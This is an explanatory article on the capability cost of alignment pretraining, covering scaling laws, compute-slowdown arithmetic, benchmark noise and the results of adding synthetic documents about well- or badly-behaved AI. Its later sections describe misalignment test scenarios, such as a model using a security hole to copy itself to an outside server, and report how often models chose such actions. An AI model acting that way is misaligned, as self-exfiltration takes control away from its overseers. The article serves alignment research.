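# Capability costs and scaling of alignment pretraining

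## What alignment pretraining and the alignment tax are

Alignment pretraining is a family of methods that try to make a language model safer by changing the data or objective of its pretraining, the first and longest stage of its training. Most safety work on language models comes later, when the model can already write, reason and code. The argument for starting earlier is that by then, pretraining has exposed the model to a great deal of text about AI systems, from science fiction to technical papers on how such systems might deceive their developers. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard et al., 2026) argues that this text shapes how the model behaves when someone addresses it as an AI assistant, and that later training may not easily overwrite the effect.

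Changing the pretraining can make the model predict ordinary text less well, get fewer test questions right, or need more computation to reach the same level. Researchers call these drawbacks the alignment tax, or sometimes the safety tax.

### The stages of training

Language models read and write tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) used a training text of 16.2 billion words, which became 22.9 billion tokens, about 1.4 per word, from a vocabulary of 50,257. At each position in a text, the model assigns every token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next. The training procedure then adjusts the model's parameters (its numerical weights) so that the model would give the actual next token slightly more probability. Pretraining repeats this step over hundreds of billions or trillions of tokens,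 mostly from the web.

Midtraining continues the same prediction task on a smaller body of better text. *OctoThinker* (2025) traces the term to a mid-2024 OpenAI job description and notes that it has no settled definition. *Mid-Training of Large Language Models*, a survey by Mo, Shi and colleagues (2025), finds that developers use the stage to improve data quality, change how large each adjustment to the parameters is, and increase how much text the model can take in at once. According to *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025), the data often includes code, mathematics and text in the form of instructions, mixed with general pretraining text.

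Pretraining produces a base model, which continues whatever text it receives. Post-training turns it into an assistant. In supervised fine-tuning, the model imitates example conversations. In preference training, it learns to favour whichever of two or more answers a judge preferred. In reinforcement learning, it writes its own answers and a scoring system rewards the good ones. When the scores come from a model of human preferences, the method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

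In the runs of Tice and colleagues, roughly 99% of the training text came before post-training. They pretrained their 6.9-billion-parameter models on 500 billion tokens, then midtrained them on 50 billion. Supervised fine-tuning used about 4 billion tokens from 2.15 million conversations, and preference training used 270,000 pairs of answers.

### Loss, perplexity and benchmark scores

Cross-entropy loss measures how badly a model predicts. For each token in a test text, take the probability that the model gave to the token that really came next, take the natural logarithm, and flip the sign. The loss is the average over all tokens, in units called nats. A model that gave every correct token a probability of one half would have a loss of about 0.69 nats. Perplexity is the same quantity on another scale:

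$$\text{perplexity} = e^{\text{loss}}$$

A loss of 2 nats corresponds to a perplexity of about 7.4, which means the model's average uncertainty is the same as if it were choosing among 7.4 equally likely tokens.

Loss is an old measure, but frontier developers still use it to guide their work. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), proposed perplexity as a common measure for comparing developers in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, and released OpenAI's own record. That record uses held-out text from the company's codebase. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculated from it that log-perplexity, which is the loss, fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. At the earlier pace, a safety measure that raised the loss on this text by 0.02 would have undone most of a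 year's progress.

A benchmark score is usually the share of a fixed set of test questions that the model answers correctly. MMLU, for instance, is a multiple-choice exam on school and professional subjects, where guessing yields 25%. In HumanEval, the model writes short Python functions, which are run against automatic tests. Testers report zero-shot scores, where the model sees only the question, and few-shot scores, where several solved examples come first. A base model often does much better with the examples because they show it what kind of answer the tester wants.

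### Ways of changing the data

Four kinds of intervention recur in this literature. Developers can add stories, news articles or papers, usually written by another language model, in which an AI system faces a temptation and acts well. They can remove harmful material, either by dropping whole documents or by excluding individual tokens from what the model learns to predict. They can rewrite a harmful passage to cover the same subject more safely. Or they can label the passage as harmful without changing its words, so that the model learns to distinguish harmful text from other text.

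Adding documents uses training tokens that could have gone to other data. Removing data can take out useful knowledge along with dangerous knowledge. Rewriting requires running another model over part of the corpus before training starts. Annotation and removal both depend on a classifier or word list that will sometimes be wrong.

### The alignment tax and its early history

An entry on the EA Forum, a discussion site for effective altruists, defines the alignment tax as the additional cost of making an AI system aligned, relative to an unaligned one. It credits the alignment researcher Paul Christiano with distinguishing between reducing the tax and getting developers to accept it, either by persuading them or by helping them coordinate.

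The alignment tax should be measured against the same model trained without the safety measure. It means little unless the safety gained is also reported, since a measure that does nothing has no tax. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (Canale, 2026) therefore defines the tax as the capability lost in bringing a model to a fixed safety target. Tice and colleagues also count engineering effort, because developers are more likely to adopt a technique that fits into their existing pipeline. The tax could in principle be negative, if the safety measure made the model more capable than the same model trained without it.

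*A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021), from Anthropic, reported the first measurements of the alignment tax. It tested a mild intervention, a 4,600-word prompt containing 14 invented conversations with a polite, helpful and accurate assistant, on seven models of 13 million to 52 billion parameters, each pretrained on 400 billion tokens. On two tests of Python programming, the prompt made the smaller models worse, apparently by confusing them, while the 13- and 52-billion-parameter models improved. On Lambada, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, there was a small tax with no clear dependence on model size, though the formatting of the questions affected scores far more than the prompt did. The paper warns that more intensive interventions might still reduce performance.

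They did in InstructGPT, OpenAI's first large demonstration of RLHF. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, post-trained versions of GPT-3 with 1.3, 6 and 175 billion parameters. People preferred the results by a wide margin, but scores fell on the reading-comprehension tests SQuAD and DROP, on HellaSwag (choosing a sensible continuation) and on French-to-English translation. The remedy was to keep some pretraining going during reinforcement learning. The training procedure then maximised

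$$\mathbb{E}\left[r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi_{\text{RL}}(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{SFT}}(y|x)}\right] + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{\text{pretraining text}}\left[\log \pi_{\text{RL}}(x)\right]$$

Here $r$ is the score that the preference model gives to answer $y$ to prompt $x$. The $\beta$ term penalises drift from the supervised model, and the $\gamma$ term rewards the model for continuing to predict pretraining text well. Adding the $\gamma$ term reduced the performance drops on every affected test and raised the HellaSwag score above GPT-3's, though DROP, SQuAD and translation still lagged. Raising $\beta$ instead lowered the reward considerably and never fully restored performance on DROP and SQuAD.

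Ouyang and colleagues warned that developers may not adopt a technique with a high alignment tax, and may instead prefer more capable but less safe models.

Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, compared RLHF models of different sizes with their base models on seven benchmarks. The small models had what the paper calls severe alignment taxes. At 13 and 52 billion parameters, RLHF raised the average zero-shot score and left the average few-shot score unchanged. TriviaQA, a test of factual knowledge, was the only benchmark that went against this trend. In a footnote, the researchers warn that extrapolating from work on small models alone could be misleading.

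### Why these results do not settle the pretraining case

All of these experiments began with a finished base model, so researchers can easily measure the tax by testing the model before and after treatment. The tax is also easier to repair, because the base model already had the abilities that were weakened. RLHF made InstructGPT worse at some tasks, and adding more pretraining text restored much of the lost ability. A model that never trained on a body of text has no such earlier ability to recover.

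Alignment pretraining and RLHF also differ in how much computation they involve. InstructGPT's 175-billion-parameter RLHF run took 60 petaflop/s-days, less than 2% of the 3,640 used to pretrain GPT-3. Alignment pretraining changes the data for the larger stage, so testing it properly means pretraining a second model from scratch. Each run took Tice and colleagues about 20,000 hours on H100 chips, which was too much for them to repeat the runs with different random seeds. Without repeats, it is hard to say whether a drop of a point or two on a benchmark is an alignment tax or chance.

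The bonus that Bai and colleagues found is also hard to apply to alignment pretraining. It appeared zero-shot but vanished few-shot, which suggests that the large models had mostly learned from RLHF what kind of answer to give, which they could learn just as well from a few solved examples. Pretraining experiments often put the treated and untreated models through identical post-training, so both get the bonus and it cancels out in the comparison.

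Ouyang and colleagues describe an early sign of a pretraining tax. In 2021, Ngo and colleagues removed every pretraining document that made a language model likely to produce certain harmful trigger phrases. Models trained on the remaining documents generated less harmful text but were slightly worse at language modelling. Whether this tax is small depends on how much computation it takes to recover the lost performance.

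### Scaling laws

Kaplan and colleagues found that loss falls as a power law in the number of parameters $N$, the number of training tokens $D$, and training compute, as long as the other two are not the bottleneck. Doubling the parameters lowers the loss by only about 5%.

The version in general use comes from a team at DeepMind. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models of 70 million to 16 billion parameters and fitted

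$$L(N,D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

$E$ is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because text is never fully predictable. $A/N^{\alpha}$ is the loss added by the model's finite size, and $B/D^{\beta}$ is the loss added by finite training data. (This $\beta$ is unrelated to the one in the InstructGPT objective.) *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) lists the fitted values as $A \approx 406.4$, $B \approx 410.7$, $\alpha \approx 0.34$ and $\beta \approx 0.28$.

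Training a model takes $C \approx 6ND$ operations, where $N is the number of parameters and $D$ is the number of training tokens. Processing one token takes about one multiplication and one addition per parameter, or $2N$ operations. Computing how to adjust the parameters takes about $4N$ more, for a total of $6N$ per token. For GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens, this gives $3.15 \times 10^{23}$ operations, within half a percent of the 3,640 petaflop/s-days OpenAI reports.

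For a model with 6.9 billion parameters trained on 550 billion tokens, the size that Tice and colleagues used, the two formulas together give a penalty of about 0.18 nats for finite size and about 0.21 nats for finite data. Doubling the tokens doubles the compute and lowers the loss by only about 0.04 nats. A safety measure that raised this model's loss by 0.04 nats would therefore have wasted about half the training run, which is the idea behind expressing a tax as a compute slowdown. The constants were fitted to DeepMind's data and tokens, so these figures are only indicative.

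Hoffmann and colleagues concluded that the best use of a given compute budget requires scaling parameters and training tokens in equal proportion, and their model, Chinchilla, used 20 tokens per parameter. Developers who want a small model that is cheap to run use many more tokens per parameter. *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) puts recent production systems at hundreds to thousands, compared with about 80 in the runs of Tice and colleagues.

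The formula is also less reliable than its popularity suggests. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) fitted it to small runs, tested it on runs with more compute, in some cases 50 times as much or more, and found that its predictions got worse as the gap widened. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) reports that the formula often fits worse than the alternatives and has little theoretical support. Canale points out that there is no established scaling law for alignment.

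Anyone deciding whether to change a pretraining corpus therefore has to answer several questions that theory does not settle. How much does each kind of change affect loss, accuracy and compute, and which effects do the usual benchmarks miss? Is the tax ever really negative? Does the safety benefit persist in larger models, with more data and much heavier post-training, and does intervening during pretraining reduce the total tax? Most experiments so far used models of 0.1 to 7 billion parameters, smaller than the 13-billion-parameter model at which Bai and colleagues saw alignment training start to improve performance instead of reducing it.

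## How a capability cost is measured

To measure an alignment tax, researchers compare a model trained with a safety measure to a baseline trained without it. They first have to decide what counts as the baseline, because adding or removing text usually changes the number of training tokens. They can then express the gap between the two models as extra loss, wasted compute or lost benchmark points, and add the cost of preparing the data.

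### Choosing the comparison model

Tice and colleagues trained their baseline on 550 billion tokens and their aligned model on the same data plus 5.5 billion tokens of synthetic documents about well-behaved AI systems. A developer who is willing to train for 1% longer can learn from this comparison whether the added documents harm capabilities. The comparison doesn't measure how much the model would have improved if the extra training had used ordinary text instead. At this dose, the improvement would have been very small. By the formula of Hoffmann and colleagues, 5.5 billion more tokens of ordinary text would have lowered the loss by about 0.0006 nats. At a dose of 10%, the reduction would be nearly 0.006 nats.

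Extra training can also hide a small loss of capability. A control model given the same amount of extra training on ordinary text can reveal it. Yamaguchi, Inaba and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior*, used such a control to study a warm-up phase in which models learn to predict artificial sequences of brackets before pretraining starts. Training on brackets for 500 steps raised average benchmark scores by 0.8, 1.4 and 1.3 points in models of 0.5, 1 and 3 billion parameters, each pretrained on 21 billion tokens. Training on ordinary text for the same number of steps changed the scores by only −0.2, +0.4 and +0.2, so the extra steps did not explain the gain. Tice and colleagues' main experiment has no control of this kind, but it includes a model trained on the same amount of documents about misaligned AI. Comparing the two treated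 models cancels the effect of training for longer.

Studies that remove text often match the token counts instead. Tice and colleagues had 453.5 billion tokens of pretraining text left after filtering, and they resampled from it to get back to 500 billion. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) did much the same when they removed text related to biological weapons from the training data of 6.9-billion-parameter models. Both models in such a comparison use the same compute, so any gap comes from the content. But the filtered model also sees some of its text twice, which a developer with more fresh text could avoid. In one version of their filter, O'Brien and colleagues replaced the midtraining documents they removed with others that a keyword list had flagged and a classifier had then approved, which kept the amount of scientific text about the same. Without such replacements,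 the filter might have done more damage to the model's general knowledge of biology.

A treated model can also learn from fewer tokens than an untreated one. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. In one method, the model still reads the medical tokens but is not trained to predict them. In another, a placeholder replaces each medical token. Either way, the model processes as many tokens as before but learns from fewer of them. The measured capability cost therefore includes both the loss of medical content and the reduced amount of training. That is the relevant figure for a developer who has run out of good text, but it is an overestimate for one who can replace the filtered tokens with other good text.

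The measured tax also depends on the test text. A model trained without medical text should predict medical text badly, so the tax is the extra loss on the retain domain. Rathi and Radford measured loss on papers from medicine, biology, and other fields. Biology tells us the most about the tax, because a filter that removes too much will probably raise loss in fields close to its target.

### Turning a loss gap into compute

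To turn a loss gap into a compute slowdown, Rathi and Radford work out how much compute an untreated model would have needed to do equally badly:

1. Train untreated models with several compute budgets and measure each one's loss on the same test text.
2. Plot the logarithm of loss against the logarithm of compute, and join the points with straight lines.
3. Train the treated model with compute $C$ and measure its loss.
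4. Find the compute $C'$ at which the untreated curve has that loss.

The compute slowdown is $C/C'$, and the share of compute lost is $1 - C'/C$. (Rathi and Radford plot the inverse ratio, $C'/C$.)

Here is an example with invented numbers. An untreated model has a loss of 2.805 nats after $10^{20}$ operations and 2.500 after $10^{21}$. A treated model, also trained with $10^{21}$ operations, has a loss of 2.525, which is 0.025 nats, or 1%, higher. In base-10 logarithms, the tenfold increase in compute lowered the untreated loss by 0.050, and the treated loss is 0.0043 above the untreated loss at $10^{21}$ operations. The treated loss is therefore 0.0043/0.050, or about 0.086, of the way from the larger untreated run's loss to the smaller run's. This puts $C'$ at $10^{20.914}$, or about $8.2 \times 10^{20}$ operations. The slowdown is 1.22, so the safety measure is equivalent to losing 18%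 of the training compute.

A 1% gap turns into 18% because loss falls so slowly with compute. If the untreated curve is a power law, $L = aC^{-b}$, then

$$\frac{C}{C'} = \left(\frac{L_{\text{treated}}}{L_{\text{untreated}}}\right)^{1/b}$$

In the example $b$ is 0.05, so the ratio of losses is raised to the 20th power. A 2% gap would equal a loss of 33% of the compute, and even a 0.2% gap would equal a loss of 4%. These figures depend heavily on $b$. With $b = 0.10$, the 1% gap would equal a loss of about 9%. Researchers therefore need to measure $b$ on the same test text as the gap, and cannot use a value from another study.

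The method is most reliable when the treated model's loss falls between those of two untreated models. If the treated model has a lower loss than the largest untreated one, $C'$ is greater than $C$ and the tax is negative, but finding $C'$ means extending the curve beyond the data. The same calculation, applied to the forget domain, measures the benefit of a filter. Rathi and Radford report a slowdown of more than 7,000-fold there.

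A slowdown at one model size need not hold at another. Held, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Relative Scaling Laws for LLMs*, trained 255 models with $10^{18}$ to $10^{20}$ operations each and modelled the ratio of two losses as a power law of its own:

$$\frac{L_{\text{treated}}}{L_{\text{untreated}}} = \gamma\, C^{\Delta b}$$

Here $\gamma$ sets the initial gap, and $\Delta b$ is the untreated model's rate of improvement minus the treated model's. If $\Delta b$ is positive, the gap widens with scale. With the invented $b$ of 0.05 and a $\Delta b$ of only 0.001, a thousandfold increase in compute would multiply the slowdown by 1.15. Held and colleagues interpret the sign of $\Delta b$ only when it is statistically significant. They warn that estimates may be unstable if the runs cover too narrow a range of scales, and that a small gap in loss can mean a large difference in what a big model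 can do.

This method requires a series of untreated models of different sizes. Tice and colleagues trained at only one size and have no curve for finding $C'$, so they report their tax in benchmark points.

### Chance differences in benchmark scores

Benchmark points are easier to understand than nats, but much noisier. Suppose two equally good models each answer a share $p$ of $n$ questions correctly. If the questions are a random sample of all those the tester might have asked, the standard error of the difference between the two scores is

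$$\sqrt{\frac{2p(1-p)}{n}}$$

By the usual 95% standard, a gap has to exceed 1.96 standard errors before it counts as more than chance.

PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning, has 1,838 two-choice questions. When two models score about 77%, the standard error of the gap between them is 1.4 points, so a gap of less than 2.7 points could easily be chance. Detecting a one-point loss at that accuracy would take about 13,600 questions. MMLU has 14,042 questions. At an accuracy of 37%, which is typical of a modest 7-billion-parameter model that has to choose between answers without seeing them listed, the standard error of the gap is 0.58 points and the threshold is 1.1 points.

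Averaging several benchmarks reduces the noise from question sampling. Seven tests like PIQA would have a combined standard error of about 0.5 points, so sampling alone would rarely produce an average drop of 4 points, the largest that Tice and colleagues found on their seven benchmarks.

The formula is also stricter than it needs to be, because it treats the two models as if they had answered different questions. Treated and untreated models normally answer the same questions and get many of the same ones wrong. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) gives formulas for paired comparisons and for questions that come in related groups. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) compared over a hundred thousand pairs of models and found that on many benchmarks the paired standard error is close to $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$, about 30% smaller than the unpaired one. On the 164 problems of HumanEval,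 at 50% accuracy, two models must differ by about 11 points in an unpaired comparison, or 8 in a paired one, for the difference to be statistically significant. Averaging over many answers to each problem reduces this to between 2 and 4 points. Readers cannot make the paired calculation if a study publishes only total scores.

### Variation between training runs

A seed is the number that starts a program's random number generator. In training, it sets the model's initial parameters, the order of the documents, or both. Two runs with different seeds produce somewhat different models even if everything else is identical.

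In *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks*, Madaan, Singh and colleagues (2024) trained ten 7-billion-parameter models on 210 billion tokens each, changing only the initial parameters. The standard deviation between runs was 0.41 points on PIQA, 0.80 on the science questions of ARC-Challenge and 1.11 on HumanEval. The difference between two runs has a standard deviation $\sqrt{2}$ times as large, so on PIQA, different initial parameters alone would often produce gaps of half a point and occasionally gaps of more than one point.

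This is smaller than the sampling error on PIQA, but a tester cannot use one in place of the other. Retraining with new seeds leaves the questions unchanged, so, as Wang points out, it cannot show whether a result would hold on different questions. A standard error accounts for the choice of questions but not for variation between training runs. If one model had a lucky seed and is slightly better at everything, more questions will only make the tester more confident in a difference that the safety measure did not cause.

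Seed variation can also be larger than sampling error. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), a fine-tuning study, found that it was about twice the ±3.4 points of sampling error on a 1,000-question test. In *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data* (2026), the standard deviation over three training seeds was 0.41 and 0.56 points for two sets of 1.34-billion-parameter models, but only 0.09 and 0.03 at 3.33 billion. Three runs are too few to show that larger models are that consistent, because the true standard deviation could plausibly be half as large or six times as large as the estimate. The same study also varied which documents were randomly selected. For one of the 3.33-billion-parameter sets, this moved scores by 0.45 points, five times as much as the training seed did. Filtering studies that resample their data to replace what they removed also make random selections like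 this.

Loss varies less than accuracy between random seeds, but it still varies. *Pretraining Transformers with Quantized Softmax in Attention* (2026) compared two baseline runs of 2.5 billion tokens with different seeds. Their losses on C4, a large collection of web text, were within about 0.001 nats of each other, but their accuracies on Lambada differed by 1.57 points. On a smaller test set of newspaper articles, their losses differed by 0.016 nats, which would have looked like a 12% loss of compute in the invented example above.

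The direct solution is to repeat the training. *ReScraper* (2026) pretrained a 400-million-parameter model with five seeds on each of two differently cleaned web corpora. The average scores on a composite benchmark were 0.154 and 0.142, with standard deviations of just under 0.004. The worst run on the better corpus beat the best run on the other, so five seeds were plenty to detect a difference of that size. But the study repeated only its smallest model, because of the expense. *PolyPythias* (2025), which provides ten seeds at each of five model sizes, found training largely stable, with some exceptions, and someone with only one pair of runs can't tell whether either is an exception.

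Researchers can also estimate a benchmark's noise from a single training run. Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025), in *Signal and Noise*, trained twenty 1-billion-parameter models, ten with different initial parameters and ten with different data orders. Benchmarks that varied a lot between these runs also varied a lot between the last few checkpoints (saved copies) of a single run. On ARC-Challenge, the final 30 checkpoints of one model spanned 1.7 points. Researchers with one treated and one untreated run can therefore at least identify which benchmarks are too noisy to trust, and can average scores over several late checkpoints. *Signal and Noise* also recommends scoring the probability that a model gives to the correct answer, instead of counting right and wrong answers. On MBPP, a set of short programming problems, this raised the signal-to-noise ratio from 2.0 to 41.8.

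### Prompt formats and scores near chance

The format of a test can change a model's score by more than any plausible capability cost. Held and colleagues tried several formats of MMLU on a range of models. The best accuracy was 82.0% when the models were shown the four options and chose a letter, but 57.7% when they rated the text of each answer without seeing the options listed. Adding questions or seeds would not remove this difference, because the formats set different tasks. The difference becomes a problem for measuring a capability cost if the text added to or removed from training makes the model more or less familiar with one format. Tice and colleagues included a billion tokens of multiple-choice questions in midtraining so that their models would know the format.

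They also asked each misalignment question in eight ways, using four wordings with two answer orders each. The error bars on their misalignment rates show the variation between these eight versions for a single trained model. Retraining that model with another seed could move the rates by more than the error bars suggest.

When a model scores near chance, a safety measure could remove much of its knowledge without lowering the score. After 210 billion tokens, the 7-billion-parameter models of Madaan and colleagues averaged 25.9% on MMLU in the letter format, where guessing yields 25%. They did have some of the knowledge, since they scored 37.5% without the letters, and the variation between seeds was also less than half as large. A 13-billion-parameter model trained on the same mixture suddenly improved at the letter format after about 800 billion tokens. Many alignment pretraining experiments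 stop well before that point. Unless the untreated model in such an experiment is clearly above 25%, an unchanged MMLU score is weak evidence that there was no capability cost. Rathi and Radford's smaller models also did too badly on question benchmarks to reveal whether filtering had any effect, so the researchers gave those tests only to their 1.8-billion-parameter models and relied on loss for the smaller ones.

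### The cost of preparing the data

Filtering and rewriting also use compute before training begins. Reading a token takes a classifier with $n$ parameters about $2n$ operations, against $6N$ for training the main model. If the classifier reads a fraction $f$ of the corpus, its cost as a share of training compute is

$$\frac{2nf}{6N} = \frac{nf}{3N}$$

O'Brien and colleagues kept $f$ low by filtering in two stages. A search for blocked keywords, which needs only ordinary processors, cleared 91.6% of the pretraining documents, leaving 8.4% for ModernBERT-large, a classifier with 395 million parameters, to review. For a 6.9-billion-parameter model, the formula gives a cost of 0.16% of training compute. Their own estimate is 0.83%, about five times as much. One likely reason is that $f$ should count tokens rather than documents, and long documents are more likely to contain two blocked keywords.

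Even their figure may understate the expense. The filtering run occupied 80 H100 chips for a day and a half, or 2,880 chip-hours. That is about 14% of the 20,000 chip-hours that Tice and colleagues needed to train a model of the same size on the same number of tokens. The chips were probably idle or poorly used for much of the filtering run, but that time still cost money.

If the aim is to catch every relevant token, the classifier has to read all the text instead of only the documents that match keywords, so $f$ is 1. Rathi and Radford's final classifier has 224 million parameters, and labelling the text with it takes about 4% as much compute as training their largest model. (The classifier consists of two networks that read in opposite directions, and if the 224 million counts only one of them, the share is 8%.) For their 61-million-parameter model, labelling the text took more compute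 than training on it. The share shrinks as models grow, as long as the same classifier remains good enough, and would be about 0.1% for a model with 70 billion parameters.

Generating text with a language model takes more compute per token than classifying it, because the generating model is usually much larger than a classifier. Tice and colleagues generated about 15 million documents, or 11 billion tokens, with several models, the largest of known size having 32 billion parameters. Rewriting takes even more compute, since the model has to read each passage as well as write a new one. The table applies the same arithmetic to a 6.9-billion-parameter model trained on 550 billion tokens. The last two rows assume that a 32-billion-parameter model does all the writing, and the 10% in the last row is hypothetical.

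| Preparation | Parameters of the model used | Share of training compute |
|---|---|---|
| Classify 8.4% of the corpus | 395 million | 0.16% |
| Classify the whole corpus | 395 million | 1.9% |
| Write 11 billion tokens | 32 billion | 3.1% |
| Rewrite 10% of the corpus | 32 billion | 31% |

Generating the text probably costs more than these figures, because models produce one token at a time, which uses chips inefficiently, and some of the generators Tice and colleagues used reason at length before answering.

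The compute used for preparation can be counted together with the compute slowdown. If preparation takes $P$ operations, the developer has used $C + P$ on a model that an untreated run could have matched with $C'$, so the share lost is $1 - C'/(C+P)$. In the invented example, preparation that takes 2% of training compute would raise the share lost from 18% to just under 20%. A developer who trains several models on the same prepared corpus can divide $P$ among them, but the full slowdown still applies to each model.

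## Adding documents about well-behaved AI

The simplest way to change a pretraining corpus is to add documents to it. Most of the evidence on how this affects capabilities comes from Tice and colleagues, who trained a family of 6.9-billion-parameter models on different kinds of text about AI. Adding documents about well-behaved AI systems cut the misalignment rate by more than half, before and after post-training. Some benchmark scores fell by up to 11 points, and the cause is unclear.

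### The experiment

Every model trained on 500 billion tokens of web text from DCLM, a public corpus, and then on 50 billion tokens of midtraining data, which included longer documents and multiple-choice questions. The four main versions differed in what their data contained about AI:

- The unfiltered model, which is the baseline, used the data unchanged.
- For the filtered model, the researchers used a keyword list to find documents about AI and replaced them with other documents from the corpus. The list flagged 9.3% of the pretraining data and 7.9% of the midtraining data.
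- The misalignment model used the unfiltered data plus about 1% of synthetic documents in which AI systems behave badly.
- The alignment model used the unfiltered data plus about 1% of synthetic documents in which AI systems behave well.

All four then went through identical post-training.

To measure misalignment, Tice and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.5 write 4,174 questions based on texts about AI safety. It based 2,671 of them on articles, essays and podcasts, and 1,503 on a textbook. Each question describes a situation and offers two actions. In one question, the model has found a security hole that would let it copy itself to an outside server, and it can either use the hole or report it. The misaligned action usually comes with a tempting justification.

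The researchers based the synthetic documents only on the article questions, so the textbook questions test whether the effect extends to new scenarios. The documents take the form of research papers, news stories, lecture transcripts, textbook chapters, science fiction and film summaries. In many of the positive ones, an AI system considers the misaligned action and rejects it for stated reasons. Two commercial models wrote about a billion tokens of this text for roughly $500, while a complete training run cost about $35,000.

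### How much safer the models became

Before post-training, the unfiltered model chose the misaligned action on 45% of the article questions. Random guessing would yield 50%, so the model was closer to indifferent than to preferring misbehavior. Filtering out AI text lowered the rate to 31%, and adding the positive documents lowered it to 9%. Adding the negative documents raised it to 51%. On the textbook questions, the rates were 40% for the unfiltered model, 22% for the filtered model and 6% for the model trained with the positive documents. The effect therefore extended to scenarios that the documents did not cover, although a single model wrote both sets of questions in the same two-option form.

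Post-training narrowed the gap without closing it. With a system prompt (a standing instruction placed before the conversation) that described the model as a "helpful, honest, and harmless" AI assistant, the misalignment rate was 34% for the unfiltered model, 28% for the filtered model and 9% for the alignment model. Without a system prompt, the rates were 35% for the unfiltered model and 13% for the alignment model.

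After post-training, the misalignment model's rate with the same system prompt was unexpectedly low, at 21% compared with the unfiltered model's 34%. Documents about badly behaved AI thus produced about half the improvement that documents about well-behaved AI did. Perhaps a model trained on many AI dilemmas, whatever their outcome, learns more from post-training. But when the researchers added the negative documents only late in training, the rate after post-training was about 42%, which does not fit that explanation.

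The documents greatly improved a lightly trained model on this test, but other training can achieve similar scores. OLMo 2 and OLMo 3, two 7-billion-parameter models from the Allen Institute for AI, had more training and never saw these documents. With the same system prompt, their misalignment rates were 8% and 13%.

The improvement persisted after further fine-tuning on 728 million tokens of multiple-choice questions and Python code. It did not consistently protect the models when the researchers fine-tuned them on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or dangerous sports recommendations. All four models then gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions as well.

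Tice and colleagues also tried adding two sets of fiction during midtraining, but neither worked nearly as well as the documents based on test scenarios. One set was 881 million tokens of public-domain novels rewritten to include a kindly AI companion, and the other was 346 million tokens of new stories about a virtuous character with an invented name. The researchers suggest that most of the tokens in fiction go to plot and scenery. If so, a developer who wants broad good character rather than good answers to a known set of dilemmas may need a much higher dose, and the capability loss measured at a 1% dose would not apply.

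### Where the benchmark scores fell

Tice and colleagues report that alignment pretraining lowered average benchmark scores by 2 to 4 percentage points, which they call a minimal safety tax. After post-training, they tested the models on seven benchmarks: MMLU, PIQA, ARC-Easy (school science questions), GSM8K (mathematical word problems), IFEval (following precise instructions), PopQA (factual recall) and CUTE (spelling and other letter operations). The table shows the models' scores in percent, with averages recalculated from the individual benchmarks. The last three columns are for models trained on unfiltered data plus the positive documents, which the researchers added throughout training, only in midtraining, or at the very end.

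| Benchmark | Unfiltered | Filtered | Added throughout | Added in midtraining | Added at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 53 | 53 | 51 | 47 | 47 |
| ARC-Easy | 85 | 83 | 74 | 83 | 83 |
| GSM8K | 35 | 35 | 30 | 37 | 36 |
| PIQA | 66 | 65 | 55 | 58 | 63 |
| IFEval | 62 | 61 | 62 | 62 | 61 |
| PopQA | 11 | 10 | 10 | 11 | 10 |
| CUTE | 33 | 28 | 31 | 32 | 32 |
| Average | 49.3 | 47.9 | 44.7 | 47.1 | 47.4 |

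The largest average drop is 4.6 points, although subtracting the paper's rounded averages gives 4. The drop is 2.1 points for midtraining and 1.9 points for the very end of training.

Scores on some individual benchmarks changed much more than these averages. When the documents were present throughout training, ARC-Easy and PIQA each fell by 11 points, while IFEval did not change. A PIQA score of 55% is only 5 points better than guessing. When the documents were added late in training, MMLU fell from 53% to 47%. The paper describes MMLU as "largely consistent", which is fair for the model that had the documents throughout but not for the two that had them late. None of the seven benchmarks tests knowledge of AI safety, the subject of the added documents.

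Most of these drops are too large to be chance variation from a limited number of test questions. ARC-Easy has 2,376 questions, so the gap between scores of 85% and 74% has a standard error of about 1.2 points, and the gap is more than nine standard errors. The PIQA gap is about seven standard errors, and the late drop on MMLU is about ten. Only the 5-point drop on GSM8K, which has 1,319 questions, is close to what chance could plausibly produce, at 2.7 standard errors.

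Variation between training runs is harder to rule out, because Tice and colleagues trained each model with only one seed. Seed experiments by Madaan and colleagues suggest that such variation would be extremely unlikely to produce an 11-point gap on PIQA, since their 7-billion-parameter models had a standard deviation of 0.41 points. But those were base models, whereas the models here had also gone through midtraining, supervised fine-tuning and preference training, any of which could amplify a small initial difference.

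The rest of the model family offers a partial substitute for repeated runs. The researchers also added the positive documents to the filtered data, and the negative documents to the unfiltered data, at the same three stages. These are the average benchmark scores, again recalculated:

| Data and documents | No documents | Throughout | Midtraining | End |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered, positive | 49.3 | 44.7 | 47.1 | 47.4 |
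| Filtered, positive | 47.9 | 46.7 | 48.4 | 47.7 |
| Unfiltered, negative | 49.3 | 46.0 | 47.9 | 48.9 |

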